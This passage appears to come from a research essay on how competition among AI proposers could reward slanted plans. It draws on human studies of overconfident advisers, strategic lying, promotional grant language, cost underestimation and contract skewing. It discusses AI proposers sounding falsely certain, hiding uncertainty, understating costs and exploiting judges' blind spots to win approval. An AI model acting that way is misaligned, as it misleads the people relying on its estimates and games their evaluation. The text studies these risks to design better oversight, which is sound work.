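As in the hours example, only a fixed mark lets a proposer stop working on persuasion once its plans pass. If the second and third rules produced equally slanted plans, and the first produced more honest ones, the rising standard would be causing the slant and the rival would not be adding to it. A developer could then avoid much of the problem by training proposers against a fixed mark, even if a council later chose between their plans. If the third rule produced the most slanted plans, competition between separate systems would be adding to the slant.

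El and Zou used something close to the second rule, because beating another attempt by the same model is much like beating that model's average. Williams and colleagues used something closer to the first, since each reply's rating didn't depend on any other reply. But the two studies used different tasks and audiences, so comparing their results can't settle the question.

The experimenter should compare the three copies at points where their approval scores have risen by the same amount. Otherwise a rule could look more harmful only because it trains the model faster. A fourth copy could train with a judge who reads two rival plans side by side, which might help the judge notice that only one mentions upkeep.

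The experiment would also need to be larger than the existing ones. If 2% of plans contained a serious misrepresentation under one rule and 3% under another, the experimenter would need about 3,800 plans from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter would also have to repeat the whole training process several times under each rule, because a model might learn a bad habit by chance in a single run.

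## Whether confident and promotional presentation wins

The models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. One easy way to be convincing is to sound certain. A proposer that writes "upkeep will cost £1 million a year" instead of "upkeep will probably cost between £1 million and £6 million" sounds more certain, but its plan is no better. It could also call its barrier innovative and robust. Psychologists have studied false certainty in people who give advice, and other researchers have counted promotional words in grant applications and scientific abstracts.

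### Advisers who compete for clients

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which some participants sold advice to others. In one study the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser had one customer and no rivals. Advisers in both studies were overconfident, meaning more certain than their accuracy justified, and their overconfidence helped them sell advice. Competition made advisers more overconfident, even in a third study where some advisers were better than others.

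Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, an investment blog's summary of a 2009 New Scientist report, describes what appears to be the same research. Volunteers earned money by correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights he had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the rounds went on. This did not happen when buyers could only accept or refuse the advice of a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

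The experiments on AI systems so far have not compared advisers with rivals to advisers without them. The result also fits the hours example, in which only a proposer with rivals had to keep outscoring them.

Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a similar "confidence arms race" among politicians. Each candidate tries to sound surer than the others, and if all of them express maximal confidence, voters learn nothing from it. Suppose every proposer tells the council that it is 95% sure of its upkeep figure, and the council knows from experience that such figures turn out right 60% of the time. The council can correct its expectations by reading each "95%" as 60%, but it can no longer tell a proposer that did a thorough study from one that guessed.

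Trusting a confident adviser makes sense when confidence comes from knowledge. Moore and Bazerman cite a 1982 review which found that confidence and later performance usually go together, though not strongly. The link also makes success in real elections hard to interpret. They describe an analysis of American presidential campaigns in which the more optimistic candidate won nine times out of ten. But a popular incumbent in a strong economy has good reason to be optimistic and would probably win anyway.

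Gaertig and Simmons (2023) point to research suggesting that some advisers deliberately overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, found in four experiments and a survey of professional advisers that people express more overconfidence when advising someone than when making judgements privately, even after the person they were advising had punished them for it. They purposely inflated their confidence when they knew that others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests.

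The advisers' failure to adapt may be specific to humans, since consistently penalizing overconfidence during training should reduce it in an AI proposer. Without that penalty, a proposer that learned to sound certain from human writing would have no incentive to stop.

### When false confidence costs the adviser

Whether exaggeration works depends largely on what the judge learns afterwards. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 participants estimated people's weights from photographs that showed only the head and shoulders. Each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true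 weight after each answer.

Participants gave the lowest credibility ratings to confident advisers who were wrong, an average of 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.84 for hesitant advisers who were wrong. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones received higher ratings than the hesitant ones, 4.00 against 3.67. False confidence reduced credibility only after participants had seen five errors in a row.

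A second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, gave some participants free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, offered it to others for a price, and gave the rest none. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

| Feedback on accuracy | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards a hesitant adviser |
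|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, accuracy had a much larger effect than confidence, and the difference between confident and hesitant advisers could easily have been due to chance. Without feedback, people followed the confident adviser almost completely, whether or not the advice was right.

When participants had to pay for feedback, the adviser's confidence also affected whether they bought it. With a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% with a hesitant one. Declining could be reasonable, because each purchase cost one lottery ticket, a photograph could earn two at most, and the feedback arrived only after the participant had given a final answer. But it meant that a confident adviser who was wrong was less likely to be found out than a hesitant one. Among participants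 who never bought feedback, confident advisers moved people by 0.83 and hesitant ones by 0.42. Among those who did, the figures were 0.67 and 0.68. However, participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may just have been more careful people.

People don't always punish false confidence after seeing an adviser fail. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants compared a confident person with a cautious one, then learned how each had performed. At first they preferred the confident person, whether that person expressed confidence in words or through tone of voice and posture. Once they learned of the poor performance, they thought less of the person who had claimed confidence in words than of the cautious one, but they still preferred the person who had only looked and sounded confident to the cautious one.

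Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. Nobody can say whether a loud voice means 60% or 95% sure, so the speaker can deny having promised anything. Their exception supports this explanation, because participants also punished a confident manner when the experimenters tied it to a specific claim that could prove false. Moore and Bazerman give the example of Joe Biden, who was safer promising to "build back better" than naming a rate of economic growth he might fail to reach.

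In a written plan, a self-assured tone, a tidy layout and a lack of caveats probably work in much the same way as a confident voice and posture do in person. A council could weaken their effect by requiring each proposer to give probabilities for several results that the council will be able to check. For example, a proposer might give a 95% chance that the soil survey will cost less than £400,000.

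Such a record exposes gross overconfidence quickly. Suppose two proposers each state 95% confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other only 60%. After five independent claims, the overconfident proposer has about a 66% chance of having made at least two errors, compared with about 2% for the other. But the claims have to be checkable while the record can still affect a decision. A proposer could be accurate about soil surveys and still be very overconfident about upkeep forty years from now.

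### An adviser who lies only when losing

A client who sees every result can still end up following the less honest adviser. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) models two advisers who see the same evidence and predict whether a lottery will produce black or white. The client follows the adviser she trusts more, but she sees both predictions and the result. Each adviser wants only to be chosen.

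In this model, the client divides her trust between the advisers in shares that add up to 1. After each result, she multiplies each adviser's share by the square of the probability that the adviser gave to the winning colour, then rescales the shares to add up to 1 again. Greater confidence therefore increases an adviser's share when the adviser is right and reduces it when the adviser is wrong.

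Suppose the favoured adviser has a share of 0.8, the ignored adviser has 0.2, and the evidence gives black a 40% chance. The favoured adviser reports this honestly. The ignored adviser has three obvious choices:

1. Report 40% too. The shares stay the same whatever happens, and the client keeps ignoring him.
2. Claim to be certain of white, the likelier colour. If white wins, his share rises to about 0.41, which still isn't enough.
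3. Claim to be certain of black. If black wins, his share rises to about 0.61 and he takes over.

The ignored adviser can't win the client back by honestly reporting that white is more likely, or by exaggerating how likely it is, because the favoured adviser will also get credit if white wins. Predicting black, against the evidence, gives the ignored adviser a 40% chance of taking over. He has little to lose if black doesn't win, because the client was already ignoring him.

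Kurvers and colleagues then tested a milder version of this strategy on people. Over twenty rounds, participants chose between an honest adviser and a strategic one, both controlled by the experimenters. The strategic adviser was honest whenever the participant had chosen it. When the participant had ignored it and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence. It never contradicted strong evidence, so it avoided obvious blunders. Across seven preregistered studies with 802 participants, the strategic adviser gained more influence than the honest one, although its recommendations were never more likely to be correct. It also did better than the honest adviser when groups decided by majority vote or discussion.

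Track records failed here because the lies concerned uncertain matters, where a lie that turns out wrong looks like bad luck. If the honest adviser is right in 60% of the cases where the two disagree, the strategic adviser will still have the better record in those cases about one time in three after five disagreements, and about one time in six after 21. A council that sees one flood plan finished per decade would need many decades to collect enough cases to tell the two advisers apart.

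This suggests that, among competing proposers, the loser of the last contest has the strongest reason to submit a bold plan that contradicts the winner's. Sometimes that would help the council, because the favoured proposer may be wrong. But a proposer with strong contrary evidence and one with nothing to lose might write much the same document, so the council could struggle to tell them apart.

### Confidence in AI systems

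RLHF can teach a model to sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. After they changed the training to correct this bias, models stated their confidence more accurately and performed about as well as before. The models studied are old by current standards, so a developer would have to test a newer reward model to know whether it has the same bias. The correction matters more for a designer of competing proposers, because it shows that developers can reduce this kind of overconfidence if they look for it.

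Users also tend to overestimate what AI systems know. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people a language model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to each answer, which users of an ordinary chat service don't see. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but didn't make the answers more accurate.

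When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's uncertainty, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the models had useful information about their reliability that they normally left out of their explanations. But these models weren't competing with a rival for users' approval. In a contest, a proposer that admits "I'm not sure about the upkeep" may lose to one that has equally good reason for doubt but doesn't mention it.

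Competition may also affect a model's confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen had ten language models take part in sixty three-round policy debates. After each round, the debaters privately rated their own chances of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the ratings should average 50%. The average rating was 72.9% at the start and rose to about 83% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance. Models that debated identical copies of themselves also became more confident, rising from 64.1% to 75.2%.

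The models gave these ratings in private, so the figures don't show that the models were exaggerating to impress a judge. The ratings also estimate the chance of winning a debate, not the chance that a plan will work. Still, they suggest that a council couldn't rely on asking a proposer how sure it is, even if the proposer wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

It might be better to ask proposers for a range of outcomes. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) sets out a plan to compare people and language models by asking for a distribution of possible answers instead of one number. If the reported distribution is narrower than the true one, the person or model is too certain. A council could ask each proposer for a distribution of upkeep costs. It wouldn't know the true distribution in advance, but it could compare earlier answers with the actual bills.

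### Promotional words in science

Scientists compete for journal space and funding, and their writing has become more promotional. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts between 1974 and 2014*, Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015) counted 25 positive words, such as "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented", in a large database of medical and biological papers. The share of abstracts containing at least one rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. The share containing negative words also rose, from 1.3% to 3.2%, while the neutral words they counted for comparison showed no such rise.

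Grant applications show the same trend. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, examined about 900,000 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1985 to 2020. They identified 139 adjectives that applicants used promotionally, 130 of which became more common. But every application in the sample had won funding, and the losing ones might have used just as many of these words or more, so the trend doesn't show whether promotional wording helped.

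In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied tens of thousands of applications, both funded and unfunded, to three funders, including the NIH. Applications with a higher percentage of promotional words were more likely to be funded, up to twice as likely. They also proposed more innovative work by the researchers' measures, and those that were funded went on to produce more papers and citations.

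The rise in promotional language has at least three possible explanations. Applicants may have to match each other's claims, as in the confidence arms race. Scientific style may have changed for reasons unrelated to competition, such as researchers imitating authors they admire. Or applicants with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically, in which case promotional language is a real indication of quality.

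Vinkers and colleagues found no comparable increase in a large collection of books, which counts against a general change in English but doesn't exclude a change specific to scientific writing. Honest signalling can't easily explain the size of the increase, because a far larger share of papers would have to be truly novel or robust in 2014 than in the 1970s, and even people who are optimistic about medical research might doubt that.

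Honest signalling could still explain the differences between applications written at the same time. Suppose that weak applications once contained two promotional words and strong ones four, and that weak ones now contain ten and strong ones twelve. A reviewer who knows the current norm can still pick out the strong ones, but an applicant with a strong idea who used only four promotional words today would look weak. In that case there would be both an arms race and an honest signal, and the results of Peng and colleagues would be compatible with the long-term trend.

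Peng and colleagues' data can't show how much of the funding advantage the words themselves caused. Innovative applicants may write more enthusiastically and win because of their ideas. The later citations are some evidence that the ideas were good, but promotional language may also have swayed the scientists who cited the work, since an applicant who writes promotional grants probably writes promotional papers. Peng and colleagues also used a computer to alter the wording and concluded that promotional language can help communicate an idea's merit, but this doesn't establish how many of the original funding decisions would have changed.

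Better evidence could help separate these explanations. If applicants use these words to match their rivals, the words should spread fastest where competition increases most, for example after a funder's success rate falls. If only style is changing, they should spread just as fast in noncompetitive documents, such as the same scientists' routine progress reports. To test whether the words signal quality, researchers could remove them from a random half of applications before review. If the projects chosen from that half turned out worse than those chosen from the other half, the words would have been helping reviewers judge quality.

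### When polished writing becomes cheap

For a signal to be honest, there must be some reason that not everyone sends it. Suppose a tailored job application improves a worker's prospects by an amount worth $10. Writing one takes $5 worth of effort for a capable worker, who understands the job, and $15 worth for a less capable one. Only the capable worker will write one, so the employer can infer that whoever sent it is capable, even if she has no interest in the writing itself. If an AI tool lowers the cost to $1 for both, they will both send tailored applications, and she will learn nothing from receiving one.

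Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. They used a language model to measure how closely each application was tailored to the job advertised. Before tools such as ChatGPT became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they weren't. These employers seem to have learned to discount tailored applications once they could no longer learn much about a worker from them.

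This is encouraging for a council that wants to ignore style, but the employers still lost useful information. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and then simulated a market in which written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than in the market before AI writing tools, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much employers can learn from other sources. They also reflect the loss of a signal that used to be informative, and the harm would have been smaller if the writing had only ever measured salesmanship.

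AI proposers start where these job applicants ended up. Any capable language model can write a polished, enthusiastic and apparently well-tailored flood plan with almost no effort. Even if promotional words still indicate better ideas among human scientists, there is no obvious reason they would among AI proposers, which can all produce the twelve words at once. The council has to look for something that is harder to produce for a bad plan. A detailed model of the river might qualify, if the council's own engineers can run it. So might a record of correct predictions, although relying on records would make it hard for a new proposer to win.

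### Testing whether judges can discount style

The employers on Freelancer.com had many applications to learn from, but a council sees few flood plans, so it would have to discount style mostly based on what someone has told it. An experiment that Moore and Bazerman describe might suggest this is difficult. The researchers gave some people false good news about their performance on a maths test and others false bad news, which changed their confidence but not their later scores. Observers who knew that the researchers had assigned confidence at random still bet money on the more confident group.

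But those observers may have believed that confidence helps people do better at maths. If so, they were wrong about psychology, but that doesn't show they were unable to ignore an irrelevant signal. A cleaner test would add the confident wording after someone had finished the plan, when it could no longer affect the plan's quality.

Experimenters could take pairs of plans from the simulated city described earlier and have an editor write every plan in both a plain style and a confident, promotional one. The facts and figures would stay the same. Judges would then choose under one of two conditions:

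- The better plan in each pair usually has the confident style, and the experimenters tell the judges so.
- The experimenters assign the styles by coin toss, and tell the judges that too.

Judges who can discount style should favour the confident plans in the first condition and ignore the style in the second. Judges who favoured confident plans equally in both would be responding to the style itself, while those who ignored confidence in both would be ignoring useful information. A simpler remedy, having an editor rewrite every plan in the same plain style before the council sees it, risks losing that information too. The most useful measure would be how much true value the judges' choices lost, because style does little damage if it only decides between plans of similar value.

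Whether confident presentation wins probably depends on the judge. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score lower on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tend to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seems to justify certainty. It also found that advisers can appear more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more from one prediction to the next. A proposer facing a reflective council could therefore learn to include a few doubts that don't weaken its case.

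A single round of testing therefore wouldn't be enough. After the judges had learned to discount confident wording, the experimenters would need to train the proposers against those judges and run the test again. If the judges lost little true value in the first test and much more in the second, they would have learned to discount confident wording but not style in general. A statistical correction like LMArena's style control could fail in the same way.

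## Whether competing bidders understate costs and risks

Governments were choosing between competing plans for railways, bridges and roads long before AI systems could write them. These projects usually go through two contests. First, promoters, such as a city that wants a tram line, compete for approval, and each estimates its project's cost. Then contractors bid to build the approved projects. Unlike a promoter's estimate, which is only a forecast, a contractor's bid is a price it may have to honour.

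### Estimates when projects are approved

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. They used the forecast that decision-makers had when they decided to build, and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of projects.

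| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All | 28% | 39 |

Forecasts had not become more accurate over 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reviewed several hundred other projects, including dams, power plants and weapons systems, and found that forecasters underestimated the costs at least as badly.

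"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" concluded that lying best explained the low estimates. It argued that if the errors were honest, forecasters should have overestimated costs about as often as they underestimated them, and should have improved with practice. It rejected optimism as the main cause because forecasters were unlikely to keep fooling themselves, as a profession, for 70 years. Promoters had a clear motive to lie, since a low estimate helped to get a project approved and they were seldom penalized for being wrong. For example, American cities competed for a limited federal budget for public transport, so a city that gave an honest figure risked losing the money to a city that understated its costs.

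There is some direct evidence of lying. Planners, engineers and economists told the researcher Martin Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. But Wachs studied only a few cases, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues say their larger study is not final proof because it has no evidence of what the forecasters intended.

They also speculate that competition might explain why roads had the smallest overruns. Most American highway money reaches the states through a formula, while rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a public vote. But the costs of tunnels and railways may simply be harder to estimate than those of roads.

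Another explanation for cost overruns is that projects change after approval. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, so the final cost covered a better railway than the one in the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave such things out at first to make a project look cheap. Each explanation could be true of some projects, and the size of an overrun doesn't show whether the promoter forgot these features or left them out on purpose.

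*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) objects that "error or lie" is a false choice that ignores how governments procure large projects. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argues that the case for over-optimism also rests on flawed methods. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier, 2018), a reply to the first critique, criticises studies that mix different starting points or remove extreme cases.

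The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which estimate it is measured from. If a promoter forecasts £100 million at approval, the contractor's price is £125 million and the final cost is £130 million, the overrun is 30% measured from the forecast but only 4% measured from the contract price. A council choosing between plans should care more about the 30% figure, because it has only the forecast when it chooses.

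### Low estimates from honest bidders

Even honest errors may not balance out among the projects that get built. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that the optimizer's curse applies to cost estimates too.

The lowest bid can understate a job's cost even when every bidder is honest. Suppose five contractors estimate the cost of a job that would cost any of them 100, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of five draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages about 88. If each contractor bids its estimate and the lowest bid wins, the job will cost about 13% more than the average winning bid. With twenty bidders, the lowest bid would average about 81.

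If a project will cost 100 and five bidders make independent estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest bid is above 100 only if all five are, which happens one time in 32. So an overrun in 86% of projects isn't surprising, even if every forecaster was honest. In this example, errors with a standard deviation of about 19 would be enough to produce the average overrun of 28%.

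Bidders who understand this can protect themselves by adding a margin. If all five added 12, the lowest bid would average about 100. But a bidder who leaves out the margin will win more often, at least until the losses put it out of business. This also weakens the argument that optimists would have learned from experience. Even if most forecasters learned to be realistic, a disproportionate share of the winning estimates would still come from those who hadn't.

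Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large the effect might be using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% more when it was 50%. Stricter selection made the overruns larger. Choosing by these unreliable estimates still gave much better projects than choosing at random.

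Eliasson and Fosgerau cite a review of 21 studies that found average overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection could account for overruns of the usual size. But they had to assume how large the errors were, because they had no data comparing forecasts with outcomes for both rejected and selected projects. They say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

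### Separating deceit from selection

The rejected projects could provide the missing evidence. If selection is the whole explanation, estimates should be right on average across all proposed projects. If promoters understate costs, estimates for the rejected projects should be too low as well. Nobody will build those projects, but a government could pay independent engineers to estimate the cost of a random sample.

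A government could also collect estimates as usual and then choose some projects by lottery, without telling promoters beforehand. A low estimate wouldn't improve a project's chances in the lottery, so favoring low estimates couldn't explain an average overrun among the projects chosen this way. The overrun might still come from honest optimism or unforeseen scope changes. To show deceit, researchers would need to know what the forecasters believed, perhaps from internal documents with a higher figure than the published one.

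Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that uses only completed projects. If selection causes projects to be overrated, the projects that turn out worst should be the most overrated, because a poor project needs a large error in its favor to be chosen. They show that this must hold if the error is added to the true value. But promoters of poor projects also have the most reason to lie, so deceit could produce the same pattern.

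Whether competing bidders understate costs would be much easier to investigate with AI proposers. An experimenter could give the same model the same plan and river data twice, asking it to estimate the cost once as a competing bidder and once for a city that has already decided to build. If the estimates it gave as a bidder were consistently lower, the selection of low bids couldn't be the reason, because no bid would have been selected yet. A model that had learned to give low estimates in every situation would pass this test, so the experimenter should also use simulated projects with known costs.

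### Making money from gaps in the contract

A low bid can hurt the client rather than the contractor, because contractors don't always have to finish the job for the price they bid. Contracts rarely cover everything that can happen. On the "Big Dig", a highway project in Boston, 12,000 changes to the contracts led to $1.6 billion in cost overruns.

Contractors can also take advantage of mistakes in the client's estimates. In a unit-price contract, the client's engineers estimate how much of each item the job will need, and contractors bid a price per unit. The lowest total at the estimated quantities wins, but the client pays for the quantities actually used. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) gives the example of a contractor who expects the job to need more asphalt and less sidewalk than the engineers do. That contractor can bid a higher price for asphalt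 and a lower one for sidewalk, which raises the payment it expects without raising its total bid.

| Item | Engineers' estimate | Contractor's estimate | Ordinary price | Skewed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Total bid** | | | **$715,250** | **$715,250** |
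| **Expected payment** | | | **$813,250** | **$833,250** |

The skewed bid's quoted price is no higher, so the bid is just as likely to win, but the contractor expects to earn $20,000 more from it.

In *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, Athey and Levin (2001) found the same trick among bidders who were buying timber. The Forest Service estimated how much of each tree species a tract contained, and companies bid a price for each species. A company that thought the Forest Service had overestimated the hemlock could offer a high price for hemlock and a low one for Douglas fir. Its total bid would look generous, but it would pay less than that when it cut the trees.

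In Forest Service timber auctions in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990, winning bids tended to be skewed in the profitable direction, and more so when the official estimate of the mix of species was less accurate. For every 5 percentage points of error in that estimate, the gap between what the winner bid and what it paid grew by about $4 per thousand board feet. But winning bids also rose by about $3.20, so the government lost only about 76 cents, which is small enough to be chance. Several companies could see the mistake, so they bid against each other until most of the potential profit went to the Forest Service.

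Skewing was also modest in the 414 Californian paving contracts that Bajari and colleagues studied. If a contractor expected the job to need 10% more of an item than the engineers had estimated, it raised its price for that item by only about a quarter of 1%. The state could reject badly skewed bids, and it could renegotiate a price if the quantity exceeded the estimate by more than 25%.

The final price of these contracts exceeded the winning bid by an average of about $155,000, or about 5% of the engineers' estimate. Contractors bid higher when they could expect changes to the contract, rather than bidding low and making up the difference through the changes. The apparent reason is that changes disrupt the work and lead to disputes. The state therefore paid for its incomplete plans in advance, through higher bids. In the version that Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis published in 2014, the costs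 of disruption and disputes account for 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid.

The 5% figure is much smaller than the 20% average overrun that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for roads. The comparison is rough because they measured from the decision to build and studied different projects, but it fits the idea that much of the understatement happens before any contractor bids.

Italian evidence is less favourable to contractors. *Awarding price, contract performance, and bids screening* (Decarolis, 2014) studied the introduction of first-price auctions, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the price it bid. Public authorities adopted these auctions at different times, which allowed a comparison of results with and without them. Winning prices fell, but renegotiation after the award erased at least half of the savings.

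### What carries over to AI proposers

These studies are about people and firms, so applying them to AI proposers is an inference. An AI proposer seems more like a promoter than a contractor, because it forecasts a cost but doesn't promise to do the work at that price. In Drexler's model, other systems carry out the plan.

As with a human promoter's estimate, the council learns the real cost only after it has chosen, when changing its mind may be expensive. Suppose the barrier's proposer estimated £40 million but the true cost is £60 million, and the city discovers this after spending £25 million. Finishing the barrier will cost another £35 million, while starting again with the embankments would cost £40 million, so the city may sensibly finish a barrier it would not have approved at £60 million.

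Contractors who bid too low can lose money, go bankrupt or end up in court. A proposer rewarded only for being chosen risks none of this, so it might understate costs more than a contractor would. But it also earns nothing from changes to the contract, so it would have no reason to leave gaps in the plan and charge for them later, unless its developer also profited from the construction. It would still have a reason to leave out anything that made the plan look expensive.

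The timber result probably doesn't apply to AI proposers either. The timber companies returned most of their advantage to the Forest Service because they competed through the money they bid. If several AI proposers noticed that the council counts only the first ten years of upkeep, they would compete by designing defences that are cheap to build but need expensive repairs in the eleventh year. The council might then spend far more on repairs than it saved on construction.

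The effect of selection applies fully to AI proposers, because it doesn't depend on motives, money or law. Its size depends on how much the proposers' errors differ. If the five honest bidders were AI systems that shared half of their error variance, the lowest estimate would average about 92 instead of 88. If they all made the same error, choosing the lowest estimate wouldn't add to the overrun. But asking all five would be no better than asking one, and any shared tendency to underestimate costs would remain.

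### Methods for getting more accurate estimates

One remedy is to check whether the lowest bidder can do the job at its price before accepting the bid. Decarolis found that this screening prevented contractors' performance from worsening, but reduced the initial savings by a third and delayed the award. If a first-price auction would initially save £12 million, renegotiation would leave at most £6 million of that. Screening would reduce the initial saving to £8 million, so it looks worthwhile if it prevents the extra renegotiation and the delay costs less than about £2 million.

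Some authorities remove the advantage of a very low bid by giving the contract to the bidder closest to the average. Decarolis (2017), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, estimated that this method fails to select the lowest bidder about two-thirds of the time. If a council chose flood plans this way, proposers might try to guess each other's figures instead of working out their own costs.

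Buyers can also consider a supplier's record. When one buyer began to do so, compliance with safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90% of the items audited, according to *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023).

Flyvbjerg's preferred remedy is reference-class forecasting, which draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes how the forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and compares the new project with that distribution. In the first practical use, for the UK Department for Transport, the reference class for roads contained 172 completed projects, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013).

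For example, a council might find ten earlier flood barriers whose costs differed from their forecasts by −5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 105%. The average overrun is 34%, so if a proposer says its barrier will cost £40 million, the council should expect about £54 million. Adding 50% to the forecast would have covered eight of the ten, so if the council wants that much protection, it should set aside £60 million. It can work out both figures without finding the mistake in the proposer's calculations.

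The method can also change which plan wins. If past embankments ran over by only 10%, embankments forecast at £40 million should cost about £44 million, so they are likely to be cheaper than the barrier even though both proposers gave the same figure. If every plan is for a barrier, the correction can't change the winner, but Eliasson and Fosgerau note that it can still help a government plan its total budget. A council considering a new kind of flood defence may have no suitable class of past projects. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges this difficulty for unfamiliar technologies.

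*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that have used reference-class forecasting. This shows that governments find the method convincing, but not how much it has reduced overruns. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the change in overruns after adoption with the change at similar governments that hadn't adopted it. Overruns could also shrink just because governments set bigger budgets, so researchers would need to check whether those governments chose better projects.

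*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) claims that the method helps against deliberate understatement as well as optimism. That seems right if proposers don't adapt. But if proposers know that the council will add 34% to the forecast for any barrier, an honest one that forecasts £60 million will have its plan treated as though it cost about £80 million. It would have to forecast about £45 million for the council to work with the true figure, so the correction would reward the understatement it was supposed to remove.

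The council could reduce this problem by adding less to a forecast when the proposer backs it with a binding quote from a builder. The builder would then lose money if the figure was too low. The council would still have to screen the quote and write a careful contract, because the builder could try to recover the loss by renegotiating.

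## Whether rivals disparage each other's plans

A proposer that has made its own plan look as cheap as it can may still gain by making a rival's plan look worse. The embankments' proposer helps the council by pointing out that the barrier costs £6 million a year to maintain, because this flaw is real and matters to the choice. Disparagement is criticism that is false, trivial or personal, such as claiming without evidence that the barrier's gates will jam, dwelling on a misspelt street name, or calling the barrier's proposer a fraud.

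A reward for winning encourages both accurate criticism and disparagement. News of the upkeep lowers the barrier's rating from 70 to 50, below the embankments' 60. A false story about jammed gates would also win the contract if the council believed it and marked the barrier down by the same amount. If the barrier really were worth 70, the city would then end up with a plan worth 10 points less. Inventing a story also takes less work than investigating a rival's plan to find a real flaw, and disparagement is the only attack available when the plan has no serious flaw.

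### The Hunger Game Debate

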